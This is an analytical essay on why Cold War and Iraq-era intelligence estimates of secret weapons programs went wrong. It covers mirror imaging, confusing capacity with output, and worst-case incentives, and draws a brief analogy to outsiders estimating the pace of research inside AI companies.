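# Mirror imaging and worst-case incentives as causes of misjudged secret programs

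## Secret programs and the estimates made of them

A secret program is a project whose owner hides its size, methods or progress from outsiders. Most of the well-documented ones are state weapons projects. A rival government has to plan its own forces before the secret comes out, so it makes an estimate, which is a judgment based on incomplete evidence about what the program has done or will do by some date. The fullest record of such estimates comes from the United States, whose intelligence agencies estimated Soviet bombers, missiles and nuclear weapons throughout the Cold War and later declassified many of the papers. Raymond Garthoff reviewed that record in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* and concluded that the estimates generally overstated the Soviet threat. There were marked exceptions, such as the estimates from 1963 to 1968, which predicted too few long-range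 missiles.

The errors behind those figures follow a few patterns. Outsiders who estimate how fast research is moving inside AI companies also work from incomplete evidence and may make the same errors.

### What an estimator has to work with

The political scientist Richard Betts, commenting on Garthoff's chapter, thought the estimating process was most useful when it forced people to distinguish between what they had observed directly, what they had deduced, and what they had assumed or guessed.

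Direct observations of the Soviet atomic program were fragmentary. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, describes one from Adolf Krebs, a German physicist whom Soviet officials took to Elektrostal, east of Moscow, for a job interview. After returning to East Germany, he crossed to the West in 1946 and reported that a German team at Elektrostal was making uranium on a production scale. Analysts could learn from such a report where uranium was being made, but not how much.

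To estimate quantities, analysts used indirect signs such as materials, buildings and electric power. *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, by Henry Lowenhaupt, describes one that he worked on. In December 1946 a chemical engineer told American officials in Berlin that a plant at Bitterfeld, in East Germany, had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for the Soviet Union. Calcium can reduce uranium compounds to uranium metal, the fuel for reactors that make plutonium for bombs. The Soviet order was soon 30 tons a month, at a purity that required distillation. Wartime German industry had used about 5 tons a month of a cruder grade, mostly for radio tubes, so the order was hard to explain by non-nuclear uses. In July 1947 a source inside the plant supplied papers showing three rail cars of calcium bound for Elektrostal.

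By mid-1949 the stock of distilled calcium was 680 tons, enough for 1,500 tons of uranium metal. A separate calculation, based on what Western geologists believed about Soviet ore, gave 850 tons of uranium as probable and 1,320 as possible. The analysts trusted the ore-based estimate over the calcium figure. Steury attributes this to their confidence in prewar geological surveys, which looked like hard science. This was the wrong choice because the Soviets were already mining deposits in the Urals of which Western analysts had no direct evidence.

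Indirect evidence could also produce accurate estimates. In *The Decryption of a Picture*, Lowenhaupt recounts how his CIA colleague Charles Reeves, who had once controlled the flow of electricity around Boston, found a photograph in a Soviet magazine in 1958. It showed the control room of the Urals power network, with a wall diagram on which a censor had taped over the names and meters. The output of a plant that makes bomb material rises in direct proportion to the power it consumes, so analysts could estimate production if they could read the diagram. Reeves recognized one power station by the pattern of its transmission lines, which a Soviet trade journal had printed. He identified others by comparing the number of dots, which he took for generators, with the number of generators British visitors had counted at the stations. After months of checking against about a hundred items from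 the Soviet press and reports from returned prisoners of war, he estimated in April 1959 that the uranium enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk was supplied with 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15 percent. Photographs taken by an American U-2 spy plane that July showed that his figure was about 10 percent too high. Lowenhaupt adds that analysts seldom get such confirmation, and because a CIA officer chose to write up this success, it doesn't show how large the errors usually were.

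The electricity a plant uses points to what it is making, while a stock of calcium shows only what someone could make with it.

When both kinds of evidence run out, analysts rely on assumptions. The first US estimate of the Soviet bomb, in October 1946, included a warning that looking ten years ahead was "at best educated guesswork". According to Steury, its drafters knew something about Soviet science and industry and about the German scientists in Soviet hands, and they interpreted this information in light of American experience.

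### Four questions

An outsider may want to know what a rival intends, what it could make, what it does make, and when. Each question requires different evidence, and estimators have often answered one using evidence about another.

In *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*, Abbot Smith, a senior CIA estimator, distinguished between what a nation can do and what it will do. He wrote that an analyst can learn to set out a nation's capabilities almost as a technique, but that predicting its actions takes judgment, experience and luck, even "divination". He gave the example of Britain, which could certainly conquer Iceland. Nobody concludes that it will, because the conquest would serve no British purpose.

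Confusing capacity with output is harder to notice when the subject is a factory. Capacity is the most that a program could produce with its known plant, materials and people, and output is what it actually produces. In December 1957, after the first Soviet test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), American estimators wrote that the Soviet Union might deploy as many as 500 by mid-1961. Garthoff gives the true number in 1961 as four. In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* (1969), Smith thought the mistaken estimate was probably based mainly on expert opinion about how many ICBMs a country could manufacture in a given time after a successful test. That opinion concerned capacity, but the number deployed depended on the Soviet leaders, who had decided to wait for a better missile.

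Estimates of a program's timing and size can also differ in accuracy. Garthoff shows that between 1954 and early 1957, US agencies expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was close to the truth. The agencies later got the number of missiles badly wrong, and in the alarm of late 1957 they also changed the expected date to 1958 or 1959.

The agencies had almost no concrete intelligence on Moscow's intentions. From 1946 to 1952 they wrote one series of papers on whether Moscow meant to start a war and another on what its forces could do if it did. The second series usually looked a year and a half to two years ahead and left aside the likelihood of war. Each new paper made the dangerous date later by about as much time as had passed since the previous one.

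### Most likely and worst-case figures

Suppose a rival has one missile plant, which could build 100 missiles a year if it ran nonstop. An analyst gives a 55 percent chance that it will build about 40 this year, a 30 percent chance of about 60, and a 15 percent chance of the full 100. Her most likely estimate is 40. Her worst-case estimate is 100, which she thinks is improbable but chooses because an underestimate would be dangerous. The plant builds 50 that year, so her most likely estimate was 10 too low and her worst-case estimate was 50 too high.

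Neither miss proves that she reasoned badly. She gave 100 as a worst case to prepare for, and it does harm only if a reader takes it as the number to expect. A second analyst might also have written 100 because he assumed that a plant able to build 100 missiles would build them. Only the reasoning behind the two figures distinguishes his confusion of capacity with output from her worst-case estimate. For dates, the worst case is the earliest one, and a date that is too early counts as an overestimate because it implies more progress than the program had made.

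US estimates included figures for both the most likely threat and the most dangerous one. Garthoff notes that nobody directly asked which of the two American policy should prepare for. That choice belonged to policymakers, but intelligence officers sometimes made it for them by favoring the worst plausible case.

The wording of estimates added a further difficulty. In 1951 American estimators called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When they then asked one another what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. According to Smith, "probable" later came by convention to mean odds of about 60 or 65 percent. An estimator who uses the word that way and judges the odds correctly will still be wrong more than a third of the time.

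### Who made the US estimates

Until late 1950 the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) was responsible for producing national estimates, which were supposed to combine the work of the other intelligence agencies. Its failure to predict the date of the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, came first among the specific complaints against it when the CIA abolished it. The Office of National Estimates replaced it and lasted until 1973. The Army, Navy and Air Force each had an intelligence branch, and through most of the 1950s these branches supplied the material on Soviet forces. When the other agencies accepted a service's mistaken figure, the mistake entered the national estimate.

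The main product was the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agreed written judgment of the US intelligence agencies. The Office of National Estimates sent the agencies a list of questions and wrote a draft from their contributions. Agency representatives argued over the text, and then their chiefs met to settle it under the Director of Central Intelligence, who also headed the CIA. The estimate was the Director's own, and the chiefs could not outvote him, but an agency that still disagreed put its dissent in a footnote.

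In February 1960, for instance, an NIE judged that Soviet forces existed mainly to deter attack and probably not for outright conquest. The chief of Air Force intelligence dissented because he thought conquest was as likely a purpose as any other. Because such footnotes survive, later readers can see which way each agency leaned and how far. By Smith's count, the agencies had produced 1,200 to 1,500 NIEs by 1969. The practice has outlasted the Cold War offices, and the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* describes much the same sequence under a Director of National Intelligence, with room for alternative views.

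### Three recurring errors

Mirror imaging means filling a gap in the evidence about a rival with one's own methods, priorities or timetable. Jack Davis, who spent half a century at the CIA as an analyst and teacher of analysts, warned in an essay that even specialists do this, because people who want a coherent picture fill the gaps with whatever would make sense to them. Bruce (2016) introduces the essay in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*.

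A second error is to treat capacity as output, as the missile estimators of 1957 seem to have done.

Estimators also lean toward the conclusion their institution rewards, whether alarming or reassuring. The reward can be money, standing, or safety from blame.

The three errors can occur together in one estimate. An air force that values long-range bombers may assume that its rival does too, treat the rival's factory space as a production plan, and find that the resulting number helps its budget. Analysts cannot tell from a wrong total how much each error contributed.

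### AI developers

An AI developer here means a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Much of what governments and the public want to know about these companies concerns work that outsiders cannot see, above all how fast the research is moving and how much the companies' own AI systems speed it up. An outside observer, meaning anyone without routine access to a developer's internal records, has to ask the same four questions as the Cold War estimator: what the company intends to build, what it could build with its computing power and staff, what it has built so far, and when the next advance will come. Answering the first two does not settle the last two.

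Unlike a hostile state, developers release their products to the public. Anyone can test a model on the day it is released, so outsiders can check their estimates far sooner than they could check most estimates of Soviet forces. The check is partial because a released model shows only what the company had finished and chose to sell, and the company may have better models it hasn't released.

Developers also volunteer some internal figures, including figures on the pace of their own research. A company chooses which figures to publish and has an interest in how they look, which is a reason to treat them with care but hardly a reason to discard them. The Soviet Union occasionally volunteered figures too. In January 1960 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his armed forces numbered 3,624,000 men. The figure in the NIE at the time was 4,325,000. Garthoff relates that the CIA pressed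 the American services to justify their higher figures in detail, and in many cases they could not. That May, all the services concurred in a special estimate that accepted Khrushchev's number as "substantially correct".

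## Mirror imaging and how it differs from sound analogy

Few rivals volunteer a figure as Khrushchev did, so estimators often resort to assuming that a rival would do what their own side would. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) illustrates this mirror imaging with two misjudgments of another country's national interest.

In 1977 US agencies had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew the country least, dismissed it because they could think of no enemy against whom South Africa could use a bomb effectively. South Africa did build nuclear weapons. Heuer's account of the dismissal comes from a former intelligence officer for the region, so it rests on one man's recollection. The failure to predict India's 1998 nuclear test is better documented in public sources. Analysts had expected India's new government not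 to test because it would fear American sanctions. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure, blamed an "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set".

Heuer did not believe that analysts could avoid mirror imaging altogether, because nobody can interpret ambiguous evidence without some prior belief about how governments behave. He accepted that if an analyst has no insight into how a rival's leaders think, asking what she would do in their place may be the only method left, but he warned against putting much confidence in the answer.

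People tend to grow more confident as they get more information, even when it doesn't make them more accurate. Heuer describes an experiment in which eight experienced horse-race handicappers predicted the results of 40 past races, first with 5 items of information per horse and then with 10, 20 and 40. On average they were no more accurate with 40 items than with 5, but they became steadily more confident. Eight people are a small sample, and a horse race is much simpler to predict than a weapons program. Still, an analyst who has wrongly assumed that a rival works as she would could easily become more confident in that assumption as she collects details that have no bearing on it.

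### Methods, priorities and timetables

An analyst can project her own country's methods, priorities or timetable onto a rival. If she assumes that the rival will make something the way her side does, she may look for the wrong kind of plant. If she assumes that it wants the same forces for the same reasons, she can get the size of a program badly wrong even when she understands the technology. She may also assume that the rival will need about as long as her side did, as American forecasters seem to have done with the first Soviet atomic bomb.

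### Iraq's calutrons

The clearest case of projected methods concerns how Iraq enriched uranium before 1991. Natural uranium contains 0.72 percent uranium-235, the form that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Nearly all the rest is the heavier uranium-238. Weapons need more than 80 percent uranium-235. The two forms behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant generally has to separate them by their small difference in mass.

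In electromagnetic separation, operators turn a uranium compound into ions (electrically charged atoms) and fire them in a beam through a vacuum tank between the poles of a large electromagnet. In the standard design, the magnetic field bends the beam into a half circle. Lighter ions turn more tightly, so the two kinds of uranium land in different pockets. The gap between the pockets equals the radius of the beam's path times the difference in mass divided by the average mass. For a radius of 100 centimeters, that is 100 × 3/238, or about 1.26 centimeters.

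Each separator's beam carries very little material. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008) calculates that producing 50 kilograms of uranium-235 a year would take at least 1,000 separators working in parallel. One pass enriches the uranium to 20 percent at most, so the plant would need about 300 more machines for a second pass. Workers also have to open the tanks, extract the product and recover the uranium that missed the pockets.

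During the Second World War the United States built 1,152 of these machines at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and called them calutrons after the University of California, where physicists had invented them. They made the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. By then a neighboring plant was enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion, in which uranium gas passes through thousands of porous barriers. The new plant could make more enriched uranium at lower cost, according to the National Park Service (2023), and closing most of the calutrons eliminated more than 20,000 jobs. The final shutdown order came in December 1946 and exempted only one building, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Bob Ellingson remembers*. The United States gave up a working process because it had found a cheaper one. It then published the technical details in stages up to the mid-1950s, believing that no country would use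 calutrons to make enough uranium for bombs.

The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991) reported that American analysts in 1990 still discounted calutrons because the machines were slow and inefficient when the United States used them. Most experts expected Iraq to follow Pakistan and use centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the two kinds of uranium in a gas. In November 1990 U.S. intelligence agencies judged that Iraq would probably have no nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. They reasoned that they had detected no formal, coordinated weapons program, according to the *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, a presidential commission on intelligence about Iraq.

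Davis and Kay, who both served on the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq, describe in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* what inspectors found after the Gulf War of early 1991. During the war, military planners had marked a large complex at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, as a possible centrifuge or missile plant. The first inspectors to visit could see that it was neither. Its largest building stood between two others full of transformers, and the site had a 175-megawatt substation, a layout that made sense for running a great many magnets. During their visit, an Iraqi engineer defected and said he had worked on a huge electromagnetic project.

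On June 28 guards kept another team out of a military compound at Fallujah but let some of its members climb a water tower. From there they saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. The convoy was carrying calutron magnet parts. Colleagues drove around the compound and photographed it while Iraqi security men fired at them. Iraq then declared its enrichment programs.

Iraqi engineers had designed the main hall at Tarmiya for 70 separators, but only 8 were running when the bombing began. At full design performance, the plant could have made 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. Iraq declared that the plant actually produced about 600 grams of uranium averaging 4 percent uranium-235, which was far too little and not enriched enough for a weapon.

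Iraq had good reasons to choose a process that the United States had dropped. It had cheap hydroelectric power, much of it unused, so the electricity bill mattered less. Any research laboratory could buy the components without an export license. Iraq ordered the iron for the magnets in rough form from a European foundry and did the final machining, which would have shown what the iron was for, at home. It had considered gaseous diffusion and rejected it, partly for fear that the purchases would attract attention. Declassified American data provided a starting design, and modern computer controls shortened the time lost between batches. Davis and Kay count the failure to allow for such improvements among the important causes of the misjudgment.

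RMI's *Lessons from Iraq* (2017) makes the plainest charge of mirror imaging, that US nuclear experts thought more about how they would make bombs than about how Iraq could. The evidence largely supports this, but mirror imaging was not the only cause. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, intelligence agencies also assumed that modern surveillance would reveal such a large, power-hungry plant early on, which was a mistake about their own abilities. The experts who expected centrifuges were also partly right, since Iraq was working on those too. Analysts could reasonably have ranked centrifuges first, but they were wrong to drop calutrons from the list. That mistake was hard to undo, and some specialists still found Iraq's choice of calutrons difficult to believe after inspectors had begun to uncover the machines.

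### Tankers and medium-range missiles

Misjudged priorities can distort an estimate even when the technology is familiar. In 1954 American estimators forecast that the Soviet Union would have 850 aerial tankers by 1959, although the Soviet air force had no experience of refueling aircraft in flight. In 1956 the forecast was still 350 to 400 by 1960 or 1961, but the Soviet Union acquired about 70.

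Garthoff attributes the forecast to what Americans would have wanted in the Soviet position. Soviet bombers were poorly suited to reaching the United States and returning. American planners put intercontinental war first, so they assumed their Soviet counterparts would build a large tanker fleet to make up for this weakness.

The same planners regarded Europe and Asia as a side theater. In 1960 they judged that the Soviet Union needed 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could hit targets in those regions but could not reach the United States. They expected the number to stay there once the Soviets had built them. Garthoff traces how the forecast then rose:

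| Date of estimate | Launchers expected | Expected by |
|---|---|---|
| February and December 1960 | 250 | mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 275–300 | 1965–66 |
| September 1961 | 350–450 | 1962–63 |
| July 1962 | 550–650 | 1965 |
| March 1963 | 700–750 | mid-1964 |

The force reached 709. Estimators had made a similar error with medium-range jet bombers, which they expected to level off at about 700 by 1958. By 1960 the Soviet Union had more than twice that number.

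Some of the rise in the missile forecast came simply because analysts kept seeing new launch sites under construction and raised their totals to match. But nobody could tell from a count of visible sites when building would stop. The estimators judged that from their idea of what the Soviet Union needed, and five times in a row before 1963 they set the need too low. Garthoff thinks a shortage of information was not the main problem.

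His diagnosis is more convincing because the errors ran in opposite directions. A general tendency to exaggerate the Soviet threat could explain why analysts counted 780 tankers that did not exist, but not why they missed more than 400 missile launchers. Analysts who believed that Moscow cared most about striking the United States would make both errors. Soviet leaders wanted weapons that could hit the American and allied nuclear strike forces close to their borders.

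This way of thinking persisted into the 1970s, when US Air Force intelligence stressed the intercontinental range that a new Soviet bomber, the Backfire, might achieve. CIA analysts correctly predicted that the Soviets would use it in the regions around their borders. These analysts were also Americans and had the same general priorities to project as their Air Force colleagues, so some analysts can resist mirror imaging.

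### Contempt for a rival's ability

An analyst who thinks little of a rival's scientists can reach the same low estimate of its progress as one who mirror-images. Two analysts might each give a rival ten years to build its first reactor. One does so because her own country took ten years. The other knows that his country took four and adds six because he thinks the rival's engineers are poor. She has assumed too much similarity, so a colleague correcting her would look for advantages or shortcuts that the rival has and her country lacked. He has assumed too little, and the colleague would instead look at the engineers' training and past work.

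Contempt for Iraqi engineers probably doesn't explain why experts misjudged Iraq, although in July 1991 the Los Angeles Times (1991) wrote of a "third-class nuclear program" that had surprised the world. The experts had expected Iraq to build centrifuges, which Erkman and colleagues rate as somewhat more sophisticated than the calutrons it built. People who despised Iraqi engineers would have been more likely to predict calutrons, the older and simpler machine.

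Mirror imaging can also lead to contempt. American estimators admitted in 1963 that they struggled to understand why Moscow gave such priority to its regional forces, and they suggested "an apparent lag" in Soviet strategic thinking. They had assumed their own priorities were the rational ones, so a different choice looked backward. Heuer advised analysts who find foreign behavior irrational to suspect that they are judging it by American values.

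### When one's own experience is good evidence

Analysts can still use what their own country has learned, because the laws of physics hold everywhere and engineers who face the same problem often reach the same solution. Charles Reeves could read the Soviet power diagram because he had run the electricity supply around Boston. The inspectors at Tarmiya also drew on American experience, using wartime records that showed how calutrons worked and what they required.

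The low opinion of calutrons before 1991 was also based on more than one country's experience. Soviet scientists worked on electromagnetic separation from 1943. In 1949, when their diffusion plant could enrich uranium only to 40 percent, a team ran its experimental calutron equipment around the clock for a month to enrich the uranium further, and obtained 400 grams of weapons-grade material. After German scientists helped fix the diffusion plant, Moscow lowered the priority of the electromagnetic work. Britain and France also built diffusion plants.

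Four nuclear powers had therefore preferred diffusion, and an analyst could fairly treat that as strong evidence about what a fifth would do. The evidence was misleading because all four were large industrial states that could equip a diffusion plant without depending on foreign suppliers who might ask questions, and Iraq was not. Their experience showed that calutrons were an expensive way to enrich uranium, which was as true in Iraq as anywhere, but not that a country with spare electricity and a need for secrecy would reject them because of the expense.

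An analogy with one's own country is sound to the extent that the rival faces the same constraints, has the same knowledge and wants the same result. Iraq differed from the United States in all three ways. Export controls limited what it could buy. It had decades of published research that the wartime Americans had lacked. And it could settle for material for a bomb or two a year, while the postwar United States wanted large quantities at a low price. An analyst could have listed most of these differences in 1990 without any secret information. The analogy behind the Soviet tanker forecast fails mainly because the two countries' goals differed, and goals are much harder to observe. When an analyst can't tell whether a rival shares her country's goals, she can still use the comparison, but she should give a wider range of estimates and say why.

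She should also be able to name evidence that would change her estimate. Heuer recommended finding the few assumptions on which a judgment depends and trying to disprove them, which people rarely do unprompted. In an experiment by the psychologist P. C. Wason, subjects saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to discover the rule behind them by proposing other sequences. The rule was any three ascending numbers, but most subjects guessed something narrower, such as ascending even numbers, and tested only sequences that fitted their guess. Of the 29 subjects, 6 got the rule right with their first answer.

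Working habits inside an agency can make this worse. The foreword to anthropologist Rob Johnston's study *Analytic Culture in the US Intelligence Community* (CIA, 2005) summarizes his finding that analysts most often start from earlier analysis and so tend to confirm it. In the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, analysts treated even Iraqi denials as support for their theory about some imported aluminum tubes. The WMD Commission concluded that the theory "almost could not be disproved".

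In the early 1960s, missile estimators saw new launch sites, raised their figures, and had the right answer by 1963. An assumption about methods is harder to correct with new evidence because it also determines what analysts look for. In 1979 an Iraqi engineer visited CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva, and asked detailed questions about how its staff had built a large magnet. Andre Gsponer, a physicist there, concluded that Iraq wanted to build calutrons. He tried to interest disarmament specialists but failed. His full account appeared only in 1995, after events had proved him right, and questions about one magnet were weak evidence by themselves. Still, an analyst who heard about the visit would have had reason to raise her estimate if she had given calutrons even a 5 percent chance, but would probably have seen nothing worth reporting if she had ruled them out.

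## The Soviet atomic bomb and the American timetable

On August 24, 1949, CIA analysts repeated their forecast that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one five days later. Mirror imaging doesn't account for most of the error, though it fits some of the evidence, since the analysts had used the wartime American bomb program as their guide to how fast a rival could go.

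### The forecasts from 1946 to 1949

ORE, the CIA's estimating office, made the first forecast in one paragraph of a paper on several Soviet weapons. Steury traces the later forecasts, including the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) and the Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee's *Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project* (1949). The CIA's director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent the 1948 estimate to President Truman.

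| Date of forecast | Earliest date for a bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 31, 1946 | 1950 | between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 15, 1947 | 1951 | none given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| July 6, 1948 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| July 1, 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| August 24, 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |

Steury observes that the forecasts became more precise and less accurate. The range ORE gave in 1946 began only four months after the actual test. By 1948 the agencies gave a single most probable date, which was almost four years too late. The earliest date they thought possible was only ten months late, but Hillenkoetter told Truman that a bomb by then was only "remotely possible".

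ORE's most probable date also moved later. In October 1946 the middle of its range was about five years away, and in July 1948 its most probable date, mid-1953, was again five years away. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, finds the same habit among forecasters in general. People who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949, often without specifying whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile.

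On September 3 an American weather plane collected radioactive dust from the test. ORE's analysts had not heard the news by September 20, when they issued another paper giving mid-1953, according to Burr (2009), who edited a collection of the declassified documents. In October Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that the agencies had been wrong by only "a few months". He was counting from the earliest date. The committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, answered by reading the most probable date aloud. McMahon's was the fairer measure, since Hillenkoetter himself had called the earliest date a remote possibility.

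### The American project as a schedule

The American program, the Manhattan Project, ran its first small reactor on December 2, 1942, to prove that uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Much larger reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, then turned uranium into plutonium, which chemists extracted for use in bombs. The United States tested its first bomb on July 16, 1945, thirty-one and a half months after the small reactor started.

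In a report of June 1, 1947, American analysts judged that the Soviets had at most a very small pilot reactor, like the American one of December 1942. They then assumed, as a worst case, that the Soviets would match the American pace from that point on. That put the "absolute lower limit" for a single Soviet bomb at January 1950.

Lowenhaupt and his colleagues later learned that the first Soviet reactor had started on Christmas Day 1946, thirty-two months before the bomb. If the analysts had known that date and assumed the same interval as in the American program, they would have forecast a test on August 8, 1949, three weeks before the actual one.

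Steury argues that the American experience did not offer a valid timeline because it left out the help the Soviets got from espionage, from captured German scientists and from what the United States published after the war. The Soviets also knew for certain that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known in 1942. These advantages should have made the Soviets faster, but poor uranium ore and an economy wrecked by the war seem to have roughly cancelled them out. The close match between the Soviet and American intervals was therefore partly luck, and no analyst in 1947 could have counted on it. Still, the borrowed interval did not cause the forecast's error, and it was a sensible choice for a fastest case, since Gordin notes that no country has yet built a bomb in less time than the Manhattan Project took.

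### Uranium as the limit

The agencies added three years to the American pace to get from the earliest date to the most probable one. They had several reasons to expect the Soviets to be slower, and a shortage of uranium appears most often in the papers.

American officials believed they had cornered the uranium supply. Under an agreement of June 1944, the United States and Britain began buying uranium around the world, and their joint trust came to control 97 percent of the known total, mostly from the Belgian Congo. The best ore was at least 50 percent uranium, while the Soviets often had to use ore of 1 or 2 percent. From April 1946 the United States also blocked exports of equipment a uranium plant might need, such as vacuum pumps. By March 1948 analysts thought Soviet atomic plants were running close to capacity for lack of equipment. Steury thinks this belief in the blockade probably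 explains why the forecast slipped to 1953.

The uranium shortage was real, and Gordin counts it among the things that most slowed the Soviets. But the analysts exaggerated it in two ways. Houghton (2013) points out in *The Principal Uncertainty* that poor ore takes longer to refine but is good enough for a bomb program. The prewar geological surveys were also a weak guide to how much ore existed. Before the war, industry used uranium mainly to make a yellow pigment, so few people had looked for it, and a region with no recorded deposits might simply not have been searched.

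In the summer of 1948, Hillenkoetter told Truman that the agencies had underestimated Soviet uranium reserves. The agencies now thought the Soviets might have up to 20 bombs in 1955 if they finished the first in 1953, or up to 50 if they finished it in 1950. They did not change their most probable date for the first bomb. Yet enough ore for 20 bombs was more than enough for one, so a shortage should have limited the size of the stockpile much more than the date of the first test.

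In a covering note to the July 1949 estimate, R. Gordon Arneson of the State Department put the uranium oxide the Soviets had already accumulated at 1,325 to 2,150 tons, with the lower figure more likely. According to Lowenhaupt, analysts estimated that about 200 tons of uranium would fill two Hanford-type reactors. By the agencies' own numbers, the Soviets had several times what they needed to start.

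### The calcium from Bitterfeld

The best evidence of a large Soviet program was the order for 30 tons of distilled calcium a month from the Bitterfeld plant. A ton of calcium is enough to make roughly two tons of uranium metal, so the order could supply about 60 tons of uranium a month. Steury puts total American calcium production at 3 to 5 tons a year, but Lowenhaupt, whose account he relied on, says that figure covered only non-atomic uses. In either case, the Soviets were ordering at least six times as much each month as American industry used in a year for non-atomic purposes.

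In their June 1947 report, the analysts wrote that the calcium pointed to two plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts, about the size of two Hanford reactors. They rejected this inference because they believed the Soviets lacked the ore. They estimated that the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground, which would have run out in less than four years at 60 tons a month. Soviet planners might instead have ordered so much calcium because they knew of more uranium. Lowenhaupt writes that this never occurred to his colleagues, and he calls the failure "hubris".

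Steury finds it incredible that ORE paid so little attention to Bitterfeld. Lowenhaupt, who is somewhat kinder, says that in 1948 and 1949 the analysts added the calcium data to their estimates as fast as they could collate them, but used the ore figures to set the upper limit. For mid-1949 they assumed either a single 250-megawatt reactor or one that used heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen). In 1956 they learned that the first Soviet production reactor had been a 100-megawatt one. Relying on the calcium data alone would thus have led them to overstate the 1949 program, although by the mid-1950s the Soviets had perhaps 700 to 800 megawatts.

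The impurity limits in the calcium order, and their later revision, could have helped more with the date than the tonnage did. Impurities such as boron absorb neutrons and can stop a chain reaction, so the Soviets told the plant how much of each it could leave in the calcium. The limits they sent in November 1946 came straight from theory. In February 1947 they replaced these with more realistic ones, based on measurements from their first reactor, which had started at Christmas. American analysts noticed the change but thought it came from experiments on a small mock-up, so their guesses ran six months late.

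The strict Soviet purity limits were the other clue, because they suggested a graphite reactor. A reactor needs a moderator to slow its neutrons, and the practical choices were graphite, which requires very pure uranium, and heavy water, which tolerates many more impurities. The Americans missed the clue because, once they had learned to make very pure uranium, they had used it in both kinds of reactor. "We assumed the Russians might well act the same way," Lowenhaupt writes.

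This was mirror imaging of a method, and it mattered because the agencies had firm evidence that the Soviets were making heavy water but had heard no rumors of suitable graphite. Arneson wrote that the Soviets could not have enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951 if they meant to rely on heavy water alone, but he did not rule out graphite. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, the head of the Soviet program had told Stalin in 1946 that they would use graphite because it was quicker.

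Arneson's note contains a second example. The agencies had evidence that the Soviets had finished a chemical plant that looked designed to extract plutonium, which should have suggested that they had plutonium to extract or soon would. But Arneson allowed that the agencies might have misread the evidence, or that the Soviets, "as we did during the war", might have built the plant before they had anything to process. The comparison with American experience made the evidence look less urgent eight weeks before the test.

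### General Groves's forecasts

General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviets to take much longer than ORE predicted. He made three different conditional forecasts in the autumn of 1945, though accounts of the case often give his forecast as 20 years. In September he told War Department officials that the Soviets would need three years for the science and five years of major effort for the industrial problems, or seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told a House committee that another country would need 5 to 20 years, depending on how hard it tried and how much secrecy it gave up. In November he told senators that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years, more likely 20, if they worked in complete secrecy.

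Groves based his estimate mainly on the state of Soviet industry. On June 1, 1945, he attended a meeting where Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked the heads of companies that had built the American plants how long the Soviets would need to copy them. Houghton takes their answers from the minutes. Walter Carpenter of DuPont said that his company had finished Hanford in 27 months with help from 10,000 to 15,000 other firms, and that the Soviets would need at least four or five years even with the basic plans. George Bucher of Westinghouse thought the Soviets could have an electromagnetic separation plant fully running in three years at the earliest, if captured Germans helped. James Rafferty of Union Carbide gave them ten years for a gaseous diffusion plant, half of that for the barriers alone. A DuPont official had already told Groves about an ammonia plant that the company built in Moscow,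 where the workers were so bad at their jobs that they "allowed machinery to pound itself to death".

Most of these answers don't support a forecast of 15 or 20 years. Carpenter's was close to the truth, since the Soviets tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima. Rafferty's ten-year estimate was for a plant the Soviets didn't need, because their first bomb used plutonium. Still, Houghton reports that Groves became more confident during the meeting that the Soviets would need over a decade. In 1948 Groves told readers of the Saturday Evening Post that the Soviets couldn't build a bomb in less than ten years even if the United States had sent them complete blueprints.

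Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, calls this "a classic case of mirror-imaging", arguing that Groves presupposed the Soviets would do things exactly as the Americans had. Groves did assume that they would need the same vast industrial effort. But the Americans had built a bomb in about three and a half years, and allowing the Soviets the same time from August 1945 would have given a forecast of early 1949. Groves's forecast of 10 or 20 years came mostly from his contempt for Soviet industry and, as Gordin adds, for Soviet engineers and scientists.

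He may also have misjudged Soviet priorities. Like everyone else, in Gordin's view, he failed to account for Stalin, who could put the bomb ahead of civilian needs in a ruined economy and strip factories from Eastern Europe to help build it. A forecast that assumed a normal peacetime pace did not apply to such a government.

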